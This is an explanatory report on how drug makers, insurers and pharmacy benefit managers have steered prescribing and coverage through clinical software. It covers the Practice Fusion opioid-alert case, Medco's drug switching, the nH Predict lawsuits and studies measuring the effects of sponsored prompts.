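The companies also presented a poster at a public symposium. According to the *Information*, the poster reported that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. That share could have fallen even if the number of opioid prescriptions rose, because the alerts were also associated with roughly 4,800 to 6,300 extra care plans a month, many of which may have been for milder pain. The poster did not analyse actual prescribing or mention that Purdue's marketing budgets had paid for the alerts.

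Practice Fusion later admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. Prosecutors concluded from this difference that the alerts had caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The comparison may overstate the effect, because doctors with many patients in pain would trigger more alerts and would also prescribe more opioids even without them. An independent estimate is therefore more reliable.

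### The settlements

On 27 January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. This included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and forfeiture of the $959,700 that Purdue had paid it. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims by the federal government and the states. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* called this the first criminal case against an EHR vendor.

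Besides the Purdue deal, the civil claims covered 13 other arrangements in which drug companies had paid for alerts that Practice Fusion allegedly intended to increase the companies' sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists the dates of all 14 arrangements, from November 2013 to August 2017. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let sponsors select the guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and in some cases write its text. In at least one case, Practice Fusion's legal department had noted that the guidance was "not the gold standard".

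The agreement does not name the sponsors or the drugs, and Practice Fusion did not admit to this part. Readers therefore can't tell from the agreement how many of the 13 gave bad advice, and some may have been as sound as a vaccine reminder.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained certification for its software by deceit. Doctors could claim federal incentive payments for using certified record systems, which had to be able to export patients' data in a standard format. According to the government, Practice Fusion told the certifying body that its software could do this when several versions could not, and later disabled the feature. Doctors who used those versions then claimed incentive payments they weren't entitled to.

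Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges for three years. In return, Practice Fusion had to publish the documents behind the case and have an independent oversight organisation approve any new sponsored alert before it went live. Practice Fusion had already removed its existing paid alerts. In March 2022, prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, and had failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and agreed to extend it by eleven weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations*.

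Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies on 24 November 2020. One was for conspiring with Practice Fusion, and the other two concerned payments to doctors and misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, Purdue's chairman, Robert S. Miller, admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids and that the company had known such payments to Practice Fusion were unlawful.

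Purdue was not sentenced until April 2026, when a judge imposed $5.5 billion in fines and penalties, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026). The federal government had agreed to collect only $225 million if Purdue settled separately with the states, local and tribal governments and others who had sued it, as OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) explains. These sums cover all of Purdue's crimes in the case, so they are weak evidence of how seriously the court took the alert.

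Prosecutors also charged Steven Mack, a Practice Fusion salesperson and a main point of contact with Purdue, with obstruction, but not over the kickback. Mack admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from a company laptop to obstruct the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, community service and a $20,000 fine, as HHS OIG's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024) reports.

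### How investigators found it

Prictor (2022) writes in the legal commentary *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* that it is unclear how the scheme came to light. But Vermont's federal prosecutors had given Seven Days a fairly detailed account, which begins with a death unrelated to either company.

Annette Monachelli, an innkeeper in Stowe, Vermont, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013 after months of headaches. Her husband sued her doctor for failing to order a scan. The clinic qualified for federal liability protection, so Owen Foster, a new government lawyer, defended it. Foster found that the doctor had ordered a scan in the clinic's record system, but nobody had carried it out. He suspected the software, made by eClinicalWorks, and started collecting complaints about it.

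The office's investigation of eClinicalWorks ended in a $155 million settlement in 2017. Prosecutors used what they had learned about record systems to look for similar problems at other vendors, including Greenway Health and Practice Fusion. They sent Practice Fusion a civil demand for documents in March 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allscripts’ Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims*. The criminal case grew out of this civil investigation.

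Practice Fusion did not tell prosecutors about its conduct in the Purdue deal, even after they asked specifically for documents about Purdue, and it told them several times that it had found nothing troubling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020). In November 2018 the prosecutors told Practice Fusion that they did not regard it as cooperating, and soon afterwards they pursued part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion changed course in spring 2019, when the prosecutors told it they were ready to bring charges. The alerts were taken down at about the same time.

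Foster acknowledged that the later cases had "snowballed" from the malpractice suit, and the prosecutors accepted that they might never have found the scheme without it. Tens of thousands of providers had seen the alerts, but by the prosecutors' account, the discovery did not start with a doctor who noticed something odd about them.

### Was it an isolated case?

Practice Fusion had 13 other arrangements like the one with Purdue. It is less clear whether other vendors sold alerts in the same way.

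*Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) searched the Justice Department's list of settlements for cases against EHR vendors since 2009 and found six, worth $379.8 million in total. Five involved alleged kickbacks, mostly rewards from the vendor to people who promoted its software to other practices. Only the Practice Fusion case concerned what doctors prescribed. The review counts only settlements, so it can't include undiscovered schemes.

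Another case came too late for the review. In November 2022 Modernizing Medicine, which makes record systems for dermatologists and other specialists, agreed to pay $45 million to resolve allegations that included taking kickbacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Modernizing Medicine Agrees to Pay $45 Million to Resolve Allegations*. As JD Supra describes the allegations, Modernizing Medicine took money from a pathology laboratory, Miraca Life Sciences, between 2010 and 2013 in exchange for steering its users to the laboratory's services. As part of the alleged scheme, Miraca donated Modernizing Medicine's software to practices, choosing them partly by how much laboratory work they would send.

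As with Practice Fusion, an outside company paid a software vendor for influence over doctors' orders. But these orders were for laboratory tests, and the alleged inducement was donated software rather than a clinical alert. Unlike the Practice Fusion case, this one began with a whistle-blower's lawsuit in 2017, according to Phillips and Cohen's *EHR provider Modernizing Medicine pays $45M to settle DOJ, whistleblower case* (2022). Miraca's successor, Inform Diagnostics, separately paid $63.5 million over its financial relationships with doctors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pathology Laboratory Agrees to Pay $63.5 Million for Providing Illegal Inducements*.

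Prictor cites the other sponsored alerts to argue that there is no reason to think the Purdue deal was isolated in the software industry. The 14 arrangements suggest that manufacturers were willing to pay for this kind of influence, but they are weaker evidence that other vendors sold it. Practice Fusion gave its software away, so it needed sponsors more than a vendor that charged for its product.

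## How have insurers and pharmacy benefit managers used software to steer treatment?

Practice Fusion's sponsors wanted doctors to prescribe more of their products. Insurers usually gain from less or cheaper treatment, while a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) can profit from either a cheaper drug or a more expensive one.

### Why a dearer drug can pay a PBM more

Suppose two cholesterol pills work equally well. Drug A costs $100 a month and carries no rebate. Drug B costs $150, but its maker pays the PBM a rebate of $60 on each month's supply. The patient pays 20% of the list price and the health plan pays the rest, minus whatever part of the rebate the PBM passes on.

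| | Patient pays | Plan pays after rebate | PBM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| Drug B, PBM keeps half the rebate | $30 | $90 | $30 |
| Drug B, PBM passes on the whole rebate | $30 | $60 | $0 |

A PBM that keeps half the rebate earns $30 a month for each patient who switches from Drug A to Drug B, while the patient and the plan each pay $10 more. Yet Drug B's maker receives only $90, compared with $100 for Drug A's maker. If the PBM passed on the whole rebate, the plan would save $20 a month by choosing Drug B. The patient would still pay $10 more, because the patient's share is based on the list price.

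Whether the rebate is bad for the plan therefore depends on who keeps the money. A doctor can't tell who keeps it from a formulary that lists Drug B as preferred.

### Medco's switching programme

Medco managed drug coverage for more than 62 million Americans in 2004. The drug maker Merck had once owned it, under the name Merck-Medco Managed Care. The Vindicator's *Federal suit against Medco targets drug-switch plan* describes a switching programme that checked what a patient was taking and searched for a less costly equivalent. According to KFF Health News' *Medco Reaches $29M Settlement With States Over Allegations of Unethical Drug Switching*, if a doctor prescribed a drug that was not on Medco's preferred list, a Medco pharmacist would phone and ask the doctor to change to one that was.

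Medco prompted prescribers by telephone rather than on a screen. The call still resembled an alert because Medco used a particular patient's prescription data to offer the prescriber an alternative.

Two Medco pharmacists and a third person complained to the federal government, which began investigating around 2000. Twenty states later brought their own claims, which they settled with Medco in April 2004. The states alleged that Medco told doctors and health plans that switching drugs saved money, but sometimes kept the savings and did not disclose that the switches increased its rebates. The Maine Attorney General's *20 Attorneys General Settle Unfair Trade Practices Claims Against Medco Health Solutions* (2004) gives the example of patients whom Medco switched from other cholesterol drugs to Zocor, a Merck drug. These patients usually needed follow-up blood tests, which they or their plans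 paid for.

A comparison of drug prices alone would have missed the cost of the tests.

Medco denied wrongdoing, according to The Vindicator's *Medco settles allegations of deceptions by 20 states*. It agreed to pay about $29.3 million, of which roughly $2.5 million went to patients who had expenses from a switch between cholesterol drugs. The settlement also barred Medco from proposing a drug with a higher net cost than the one prescribed, replacing a drug that had a generic equivalent with one that had none, or using a switch to avoid competition from generics. Medco could propose only one switch per patient per drug class every two years. It had to disclose its financial incentive for certain switches, get the prescriber's verifiable approval for every switch and tell patients they could refuse.

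Which switches the first rule blocks depends on how net cost is calculated. In the example above, the patient and the plan together pay $120 for Drug B and $100 for Drug A, so the rule would block the switch. If the calculation deducts the whole rebate, including the half that the PBM keeps, Drug B's net cost is $90 and the rule would allow the switch. The doctor's only protection would then be the disclosure of the PBM's incentive.

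The federal case took longer. In 2003 prosecutors alleged that drug makers' payments had corrupted the switching programme, and The Vindicator put such payments at $430 million. Medco acknowledged some of the violations in the complaint but called them isolated, long past and since corrected. The suit also accused Medco of pressing doctors to switch patients to its former owner's drugs, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Pharmacy giant Medco settles probe with states*.

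Medco settled with the federal government in October 2006 for $155 million plus interest. The Department of Justice's *Medco to Pay U.S. $155 Million to Settle False Claims Act Cases* (2006) lists allegations that Medco took payments to favour manufacturers' products on its published drug list and, to earn undisclosed rebates, dispensed drugs other than those prescribed. The government also alleged that Medco had supplied too few pills, cancelled prescriptions it couldn't fill on time and paid health plans for their business. The $155 million covers all of these allegations, so it doesn't show how much the government attributed to the steering.

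Express Scripts later settled with a group of states as well, paying $9.3 million, including up to $25 each for patients who had needed visits or tests because of a switch, and Caremark settled with 29 states, according to Legal Newsline's *Express Scripts enters into $9.3 million settlement with states*. The settlements by Medco, Express Scripts and Caremark are better evidence of an industry-wide practice than anything in the record on sponsored alerts, where Practice Fusion remains the only vendor known to have settled such a case.

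### Formulary prompts on the prescribing screen

Electronic prescribing let insurers show doctors which drugs the insurers preferred before the prescription reached a pharmacy. The software displays a drug's formulary tier as the doctor selects it, and some versions interrupt the doctor to suggest a preferred alternative.

Insurers in Massachusetts sponsored a system of this kind, which Fischer and colleagues examined in a 2008 study of 1.5 million patients. They estimated that the system would save $845,000 in drug costs per 100,000 patients, or $8.45 a patient, if a fifth of prescribing went through it, according to *Giving formulary and drug cost information to providers*, a later study that compares its results with theirs.

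Smaller studies also estimated savings. McMullin and colleagues compared 38 primary care providers, half of whom had electronic prescribing with advice on preferred drugs, and estimated savings of $1.07 per member per month. Zuker and colleagues studied 647 providers and estimated savings of 4% of drug costs.

*Giving formulary and drug cost information to providers* tested a simpler tool, a website where providers could look up drug costs and formularies. Yearly drug costs per patient rose by an average of $208 less when providers had access to it. That figure looks too large to generalise. Fischer's estimate would rise only to about $42 a patient even if every Massachusetts prescription had gone through the sponsored system. The website study did not assign providers at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the $208.

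Prompts like these can help patients, because doctors deal with many insurers and can't remember each drug's tier on every formulary. A patient who faces a high copayment may never collect the prescription, and a prompt that finds an equivalent drug on a lower tier could prevent that. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand, so switching to one can save money without making treatment worse. In such cases, both the insurer and the patient benefit.

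The evidence that insurers save money is stronger than the evidence that patients do. In the website study, patients' own spending did not fall and they did not take more of their medication. The three earlier studies did not report either outcome. *The Challenges of Electronic Health Records and Diabetes Electronic Prescribing*, a review about low-income patients, describes a study of prompts that doctors had to respond to before continuing. Prescriptions moved towards preferred drugs, but patients' out-of-pocket costs changed only slightly. Patients might benefit indirectly if insurers used the savings to hold down premiums, but none of these studies shows that insurers did so.

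A formulary prompt also reproduces any flaws in the formulary it draws on. If a PBM has put Drug B on the preferred tier because it keeps half of that drug's rebate, the software will recommend Drug B to every doctor who tries to prescribe Drug A, even if nobody has tampered with the prompt.

### From advice to refusal

A doctor who disagrees with a formulary prompt can usually dismiss it and prescribe the original drug. When an insurer refuses to pay, the doctor's order stands, but the patient has to find the money or go without. A refusal is easier to notice than a biased prompt because the patient receives a notice and can appeal, though the patient may not learn whether software played a part in the decision.

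The main dispute over such software concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. These are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays the plans a set amount per member, so a plan keeps more if a member spends fewer days in a nursing facility.

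nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, went into rehabilitation after breaking a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, is a less neutral source than the court papers.

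Lokken's estate and other patients or their representatives sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of physicians to decide how much care to cover, overrode the patients' own doctors, and threatened to fire employees who did not follow the tool's criteria. They also allege that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out these claims without deciding whether they are true.

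Journalists often report that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. Those could include very few mistakes, or many that sick, elderly people were in no position to contest.

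### What UnitedHealth replies

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, therapists and similar professionals, who can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. If a coordinator can't establish medical necessity, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case against Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth says these physicians do not rely on nH Predict, which it describes as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient is discharged.

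The 2025 ruling said UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". That may have been the court's shorthand for denying that the tool decides coverage, because the 2026 filing describes in some detail how coordinators use it.

One of those uses could affect coverage even if everything UnitedHealth says is correct. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to next review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although UnitedHealth says the coordinators make the final choice of date. If the tool predicts a 14-day stay for one patient and a 25-day stay for another, and the coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly, the first patient's case can go 11 days sooner to a physician who has the power to end coverage. The physician may judge both cases properly, but the prediction has still influenced when each patient's coverage is at risk.

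Potter describes a stronger form of influence. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers enforced such a target, coordinators had a reason to follow the prediction even when they disagreed with it.

UnitedHealth also defends the general aim, pointing out in its filing that Congress created these private plans partly to control costs and that Medicare's administrators regard insurers' reviews as a way to "reduce inappropriate utilization". A nursing facility paid by the day may keep patients longer than they need, so a shorter stay doesn't prove that care was worse. That doesn't justify ending a stay that a patient still needs, and the court papers don't yet show how often this happened.

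### What the courts have decided

By autumn 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict caused improper denials. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must disclose.

Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had, but in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused them from the requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials after each successful appeal and paid off the few cases that got near the end. Tunheim had to assume at this stage of the case that the allegations were true, and he reasoned that patients treated this way could hardly ever complete the process.

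Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare rules override state law on the same subject. Those claims would have required the court to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions, or its methods of reaching them, were reasonable. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, and the court can compare that promise with what UnitedHealth did without applying Medicare's rules.

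The remaining legal question is much narrower than the public argument about the tool. Either the plaintiffs or UnitedHealth could win, whether or not nH Predict's estimates were accurate. Another insurer could perhaps avoid a similar claim by saying in its policy documents that it uses software.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over material on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, how care coordinators were evaluated and paid, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines.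 The plaintiffs can therefore investigate how managers used the predictions, but they will find it harder to test whether the predicted lengths of care were too short.

The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the physician-led decisions they were promised. On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a "filed-rate" defence, which broadly holds that courts should not second-guess prices that a regulator has reviewed. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting class-action status and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Elkins told the parties in September to propose extensions, so these dates may be pushed back.

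Humana, which also hired naviHealth, faces a similar suit. Under the *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case, the two sides will argue over class status until April 2027. Potter also describes a case against Cigna, whose doctors allegedly used a system called PxDx to reject claims in batches, at about one a second.

### Denial rates and internal documents

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019, the year naviHealth began managing this care.

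The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth was introducing several kinds of automation at once, and the Senate staff left open whether software or human discretion drove the increase. The denial rates cover requests to enter a facility, so they don't measure UnitedHealth's decisions to stop paying for stays that had already begun, which are the main subject of the lead plaintiffs' claims.

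In early 2021 UnitedHealth tested a model that made reviews faster but also produced more denials. Minutes of an internal meeting attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, and a committee tentatively approved the model the next month. If the minutes are right, the model corrected wrongful approvals, but an independent reviewer would want to know whether anyone looked as hard for wrongful denials.

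CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" of hospital and other inpatient admissions and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought it should deny. In 2021, CVS began using AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. Some of the care CVS avoided paying for may have been unnecessary. But a company that judges a model by its savings will tend to prefer one that errs towards refusal, even if nobody instructs the model to refuse care that patients need.

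### Diagnoses that raise an insurer's income

Insurers sometimes gain when patients look sicker. Medicare pays private plans more for members with more serious recorded illnesses, so a plan can profit when a doctor adds a diagnosis to the record, even if the patient's treatment stays the same. A prompt that suggests diagnoses could help a doctor notice a neglected illness, or encourage the doctor to record one the patient doesn't have.

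The incentive has led to allegations of fraud. Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits* reports a $56.5 million federal settlement with two health assessment companies and the founder of one of them. Whistleblowers had accused them of giving private Medicare insurers false information about patients' diagnoses. The allegations are not evidence that an insurer used prompts in doctors' software to obtain those diagnoses.

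## Do sponsored prompts change what doctors prescribe?

Practice Fusion's opioid alerts probably changed what doctors prescribed. While the alerts ran, doctors who had adopted its software cut back on extended-release opioids more slowly than comparable doctors, and the gap was wider on average in the years after the alerts stopped. Advertisements in Medical Director had no measurable effect on which brands Australian GPs chose. In a randomised trial funded by AstraZeneca, an alert based on heart failure guidelines led doctors to add a recommended drug for about one extra patient in 14.

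### Advertisements in Medical Director

Henderson and colleagues used data from a national survey in which randomly selected GPs each recorded 100 consecutive patient visits. They compared 773 GPs who used Medical Director between November 2003 and March 2005 with 449 who used other software or did no clinical work on a computer. Together the two groups wrote about 101,000 prescriptions.

The advertisements could change every month, and nobody had recorded which ones a GP saw on a given day. Henderson and colleagues therefore studied seven products that the program had advertised throughout: the cholesterol drug Lipitor; the blood-pressure drugs Micardis, Norvasc, Natrilix and Zanidip; the anti-inflammatory Mobic; and the stomach-acid drug Nexium. For each, they measured how often GPs prescribing from that drug class chose the advertised brand.

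Medical Director's users were more likely to be under 45, work outside major cities and belong to accredited practices. They were less likely to see all their patients free of charge. The investigators adjusted for these differences and for working hours.

An odds ratio of 1 means that both groups chose the brand equally often, and a lower ratio means that GPs who used Medical Director chose it less. The ratios were 1.02 for Mobic and Norvasc, 0.98 for Micardis, 0.90 for Lipitor, 0.88 for Zanidip and 0.80 for Natrilix, all close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. For all seven products together the ratio was 0.96 (P = 0.42), meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 42% of the time if the advertisements had no effect.

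Nexium was the exception, with a ratio of 0.78 (P = 0.02), so GPs who could see its advertisements prescribed it less. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the advertisement may have annoyed GPs because it also appeared continually in the tool for ordering pathology tests. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since with seven independent comparisons, the probability that at least one will reach P < 0.05 is about 30% even if no advertisement has any effect.

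The pooled result does not rule out a profitable effect. The odds ratio and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.06. Suppose an advertised brand normally gets 30% of the prescriptions in its class. An odds ratio of 1.06, the upper limit, would raise its share to 31.2%, or half an extra prescription a month for a GP who writes 40 in that class. If each prescription were worth A$20 to the manufacturer, the advertisement would earn A$10 per GP per month, while even a full-screen advertisement cost less than 50 cents.

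### What the Australian comparison could have missed

Most prescriptions for chronic disease repeat a GP's earlier choice, which a banner is unlikely to change. Henderson and colleagues wanted to analyze first prescriptions alone but had too few.

Reeve, Mackson and colleagues (2008) objected in a letter to the journal that the study had not measured other promotion, such as sales visits, print advertisements and free samples. They argued that these methods reinforce one another, so a banner that does little by itself might still make a sales visit more effective.

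In *Do advertisements in clinical software influence prescribing?*, Mansfield (2008) added that companies might have sent fewer representatives to GPs who saw the banners and more to those who didn't. Prescribing of the brand could then have risen in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal the banners' effect. Mansfield also pointed out that all seven products had been on sale for more than a year, while advertising works best for new drugs. And because the investigators measured each brand's share of its class, they could not have detected whether an advertisement led GPs to treat more patients with that class of drug.

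Mansfield seriously considered whether the advertisements had failed or even backfired. Patients can often see the screen, so a doctor might avoid the advertised drug so as not to look biased. That would also be a bias, and harmful if the advertised drug were the best choice.

Mansfield guessed that companies might keep paying because they cared less about immediate sales than about gaining influence over future decision support. There was already some sign of this. According to Reeve and colleagues, Medical Director had since introduced "drug support" prompts, which were linked to particular drugs and carried information from a sponsor. They looked much like the program's drug interaction warnings, so a GP might not recognise them as advertising. Henderson's data ended too early to cover them.

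### Comparing Practice Fusion's users with other doctors

Li and Zhou (2025) measured the effect of prompts that doctors had no reason to recognise as advertising. Management Science has accepted their study, *The Impact of Manipulated Clinical Decision Support Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*.

Li and Zhou identified Practice Fusion's users from the public records of the federal incentive programme for certified record systems. Of the 57,138 doctors in their sample, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion. The others worked in the same areas and specialties but used different software for outpatient care. Li and Zhou added Medicare's yearly prescription figures for each doctor from 2013 to 2021. These figures count filled prescriptions and group extended-release opioids from every manufacturer as "long-acting".

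The study is a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much prescribing changed in the two groups. Its main equation is:

Yᵢₖₜ = α + β(PFᵢ × Postₜ) + γ′Xᵢₜ + δᵢ + μₖₜ + εᵢₖₜ

- Y is the opioid prescribing of doctor *i* in area *k* and year *t*. For most results it is the logarithm of one plus the number of claims.
- PF is 1 if the doctor had adopted Practice Fusion and 0 otherwise. Post is 1 from 2016 onwards and 0 before. Their product is therefore 1 only for adopters from 2016 on, and β, the number of interest, is the extra change among those doctors.
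- X describes the doctor's patients, including their average age, sex, ethnicity and health risk, and γ′ holds the weight given to each characteristic.
- δ is a separate baseline for every doctor, which removes lasting differences such as one doctor treating more cancer pain than another.
- μ is a separate adjustment for every area in every year, which removes anything that affected all the doctors there, such as a new state law.
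- α is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Li and Zhou estimated the equation twice. They first compared 2013–15 with 2016–18, when the alerts were running, and then compared 2013–15 with 2019–21.

The unadjusted averages show where the result comes from:

| Extended-release opioid claims per doctor per year | 2013–15 | 2016–18 | 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion adopters | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
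| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as regulators and the public turned against opioids. Between the first two periods, it fell by 3.6 claims among the comparison doctors but by only 2.5 among the adopters, a difference of 1.1 claims a year.

After the adjustments, Li and Zhou estimated that adopters had 5.9% more claims in 2016–18 than they would otherwise have had. The average doctor in the sample had 13.5 claims a year, so this is about 0.8 extra claims a year per doctor. The estimate for 2019–21 was 11.6%.

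In 2016–18, doctors who used the biased software prescribed slightly less of these drugs than other doctors, but 5.9% more than they would probably have prescribed without the alerts. Columbia Business School, where Li works, announced the result somewhat inaccurately, saying that users had prescribed nearly 6% more than other doctors.

An extra 0.8 claims a year from each of 5,401 doctors adds up to about 13,000 over three years. That total covers only Medicare patients and a fraction of Practice Fusion's users, so the prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands of extra prescriptions is plausible. Li and Zhou estimate the extra cost to Medicare at about $2 million a year and say this closely matches Practice Fusion's own forecast. However, $2 million is less than a quarter of the forecast's low end of $8.46 million, though the forecast wasn't limited to Medicare.

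### Could something else explain the gap?

Li and Zhou didn't know whether a particular doctor had ever received an alert. Some adopters may have stopped using Practice Fusion. Switching was rare while the federal programme ran, but the programme's records stop in 2016. Some comparison doctors may also have used Practice Fusion without joining the programme. Either error would make the two groups more alike and so shrink the estimate. Counting all of 2016 as exposed would also shrink it, because the alerts didn't start until July.

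Doctors with no claims are a bigger problem for the percentages. At least half of the yearly records contain no claims for extended-release opioids. On the scale that Li and Zhou used, an increase from 0 claims to 1 counts as much as an increase from 9 to 19. They therefore repeated the analysis with Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, and estimated increases of 5.1% for 2016–18 and 11.0% for 2019–21. This excluded more than half of the observations, mostly because a percentage change can't be calculated for a doctor who never prescribes these drugs. Li and Zhou also analyzed the number of claims directly, with extreme values capped, and found 0.74 extra claims per doctor in the first period and 1.43 in the second.

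The estimate for claims holds up well, but the original method implies about 44 extra days of supply per doctor per year, while the plain count implies only 21. The $2 million cost estimate is based on the original method, so it may also be too high.

More fundamentally, the adopters might have cut back more slowly even without the alerts. They started from a lower level, so their claims had less room to fall. But if their claims had fallen by the same proportion as the comparison doctors', they would have averaged 12.8 in 2016–18 rather than 13.7.

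Practice Fusion was also free, which may have attracted small practices without formal opioid policies. Li and Zhou's best answer to this concern is that claims for immediate-release opioids did not rise among adopters relative to the comparison group. A practice that was slow to respond to the opioid crisis would presumably have been slow to cut back on those drugs too. Claims for antibiotics and antipsychotics, which the pain alerts did not promote, did not rise relative to the comparison group either.

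The two groups had also followed similar trends before 2016, though three years is a short period to judge from. Li and Zhou calculated how far the groups could have drifted apart for other reasons without overturning the result, using the largest year-to-year divergence before the alerts for comparison. The effect stayed statistically significant at the 5% level if later divergences from other causes were up to three-quarters of that size, but only at the 10% level if they were equally large.

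Purdue's sales visits don't seem to explain the gap. When Li and Zhou accounted for which doctors received meals, travel or other payments from Purdue, the estimate fell only from 5.9% to 5.5%.

All 5,401 adopters used the same vendor, a limitation that no check can fully overcome. If something else changed for Practice Fusion's customers in 2016 and affected only extended-release opioids, the study's estimate of the alerts' effect would also include the effect of that change. It's hard to think of a likely candidate, so the alerts remain the best explanation for at least part of the gap.

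Li and Zhou also looked for the effect among 43 million privately insured people. These data identify Purdue's products but not the prescribing doctor, so the researchers compared areas with more and fewer Practice Fusion adopters. Their estimate implies that an area with twice the average number of adopters would have spent about 40% more on Purdue's products in 2019–21, relative to its earlier spending. The alerts can't account for an effect that large, because adopters were only about a tenth of the doctors in the Medicare sample and their own opioid costs rose by an estimated 31%. Areas with many adopters probably differed in other ways.

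### Why did the gap outlast the alerts?

The estimated effect is larger after the alerts ended, partly because the 2016–18 estimate averages over a period when the gap was still widening, including six months before the alerts began. Li and Zhou's yearly estimates show the gap widening until about 2019 and then levelling off, so the later average reflects nearly the full gap.

Li and Zhou think the alerts changed doctors' habits and that each year of exposure strengthened the change. They used a machine-learning model to separate the immediate effect of an alert from the effect of exposure in previous years, and attributed 54% of the 2016–18 effect to habit. But they assumed in the model that habits build up this way, so the 54% isn't evidence that they do. The gap between the two groups widened by about the same amount each year, which could also have happened if they were drifting apart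 for some other reason. But the gap levelled off after the alerts ended, which makes that less likely.

Another possible explanation is that prescribing stayed high because patients who started OxyContin in 2017, for example, were still taking it in 2020. Li and Zhou tested this with doctors who moved after 2019 and so had to treat mostly new patients. The lasting effect was 15.3% among doctors who changed their main affiliation, such as a hospital or medical group, and 13.9% among those who moved to another city, though the second result was significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for doctors who moved to another state was 39.5%, but it came from a much smaller sample and is too large to take literally. The effect persisted after doctors moved, which supports the habit explanation.

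The hospital default for platelet counts, by contrast, had almost no effect after the investigators removed it. A default can work without doctors noticing it, so they may have nothing to remember once it is gone. An alert that repeatedly lists opioids beside physical therapy might leave doctors thinking that opioids are an ordinary choice.

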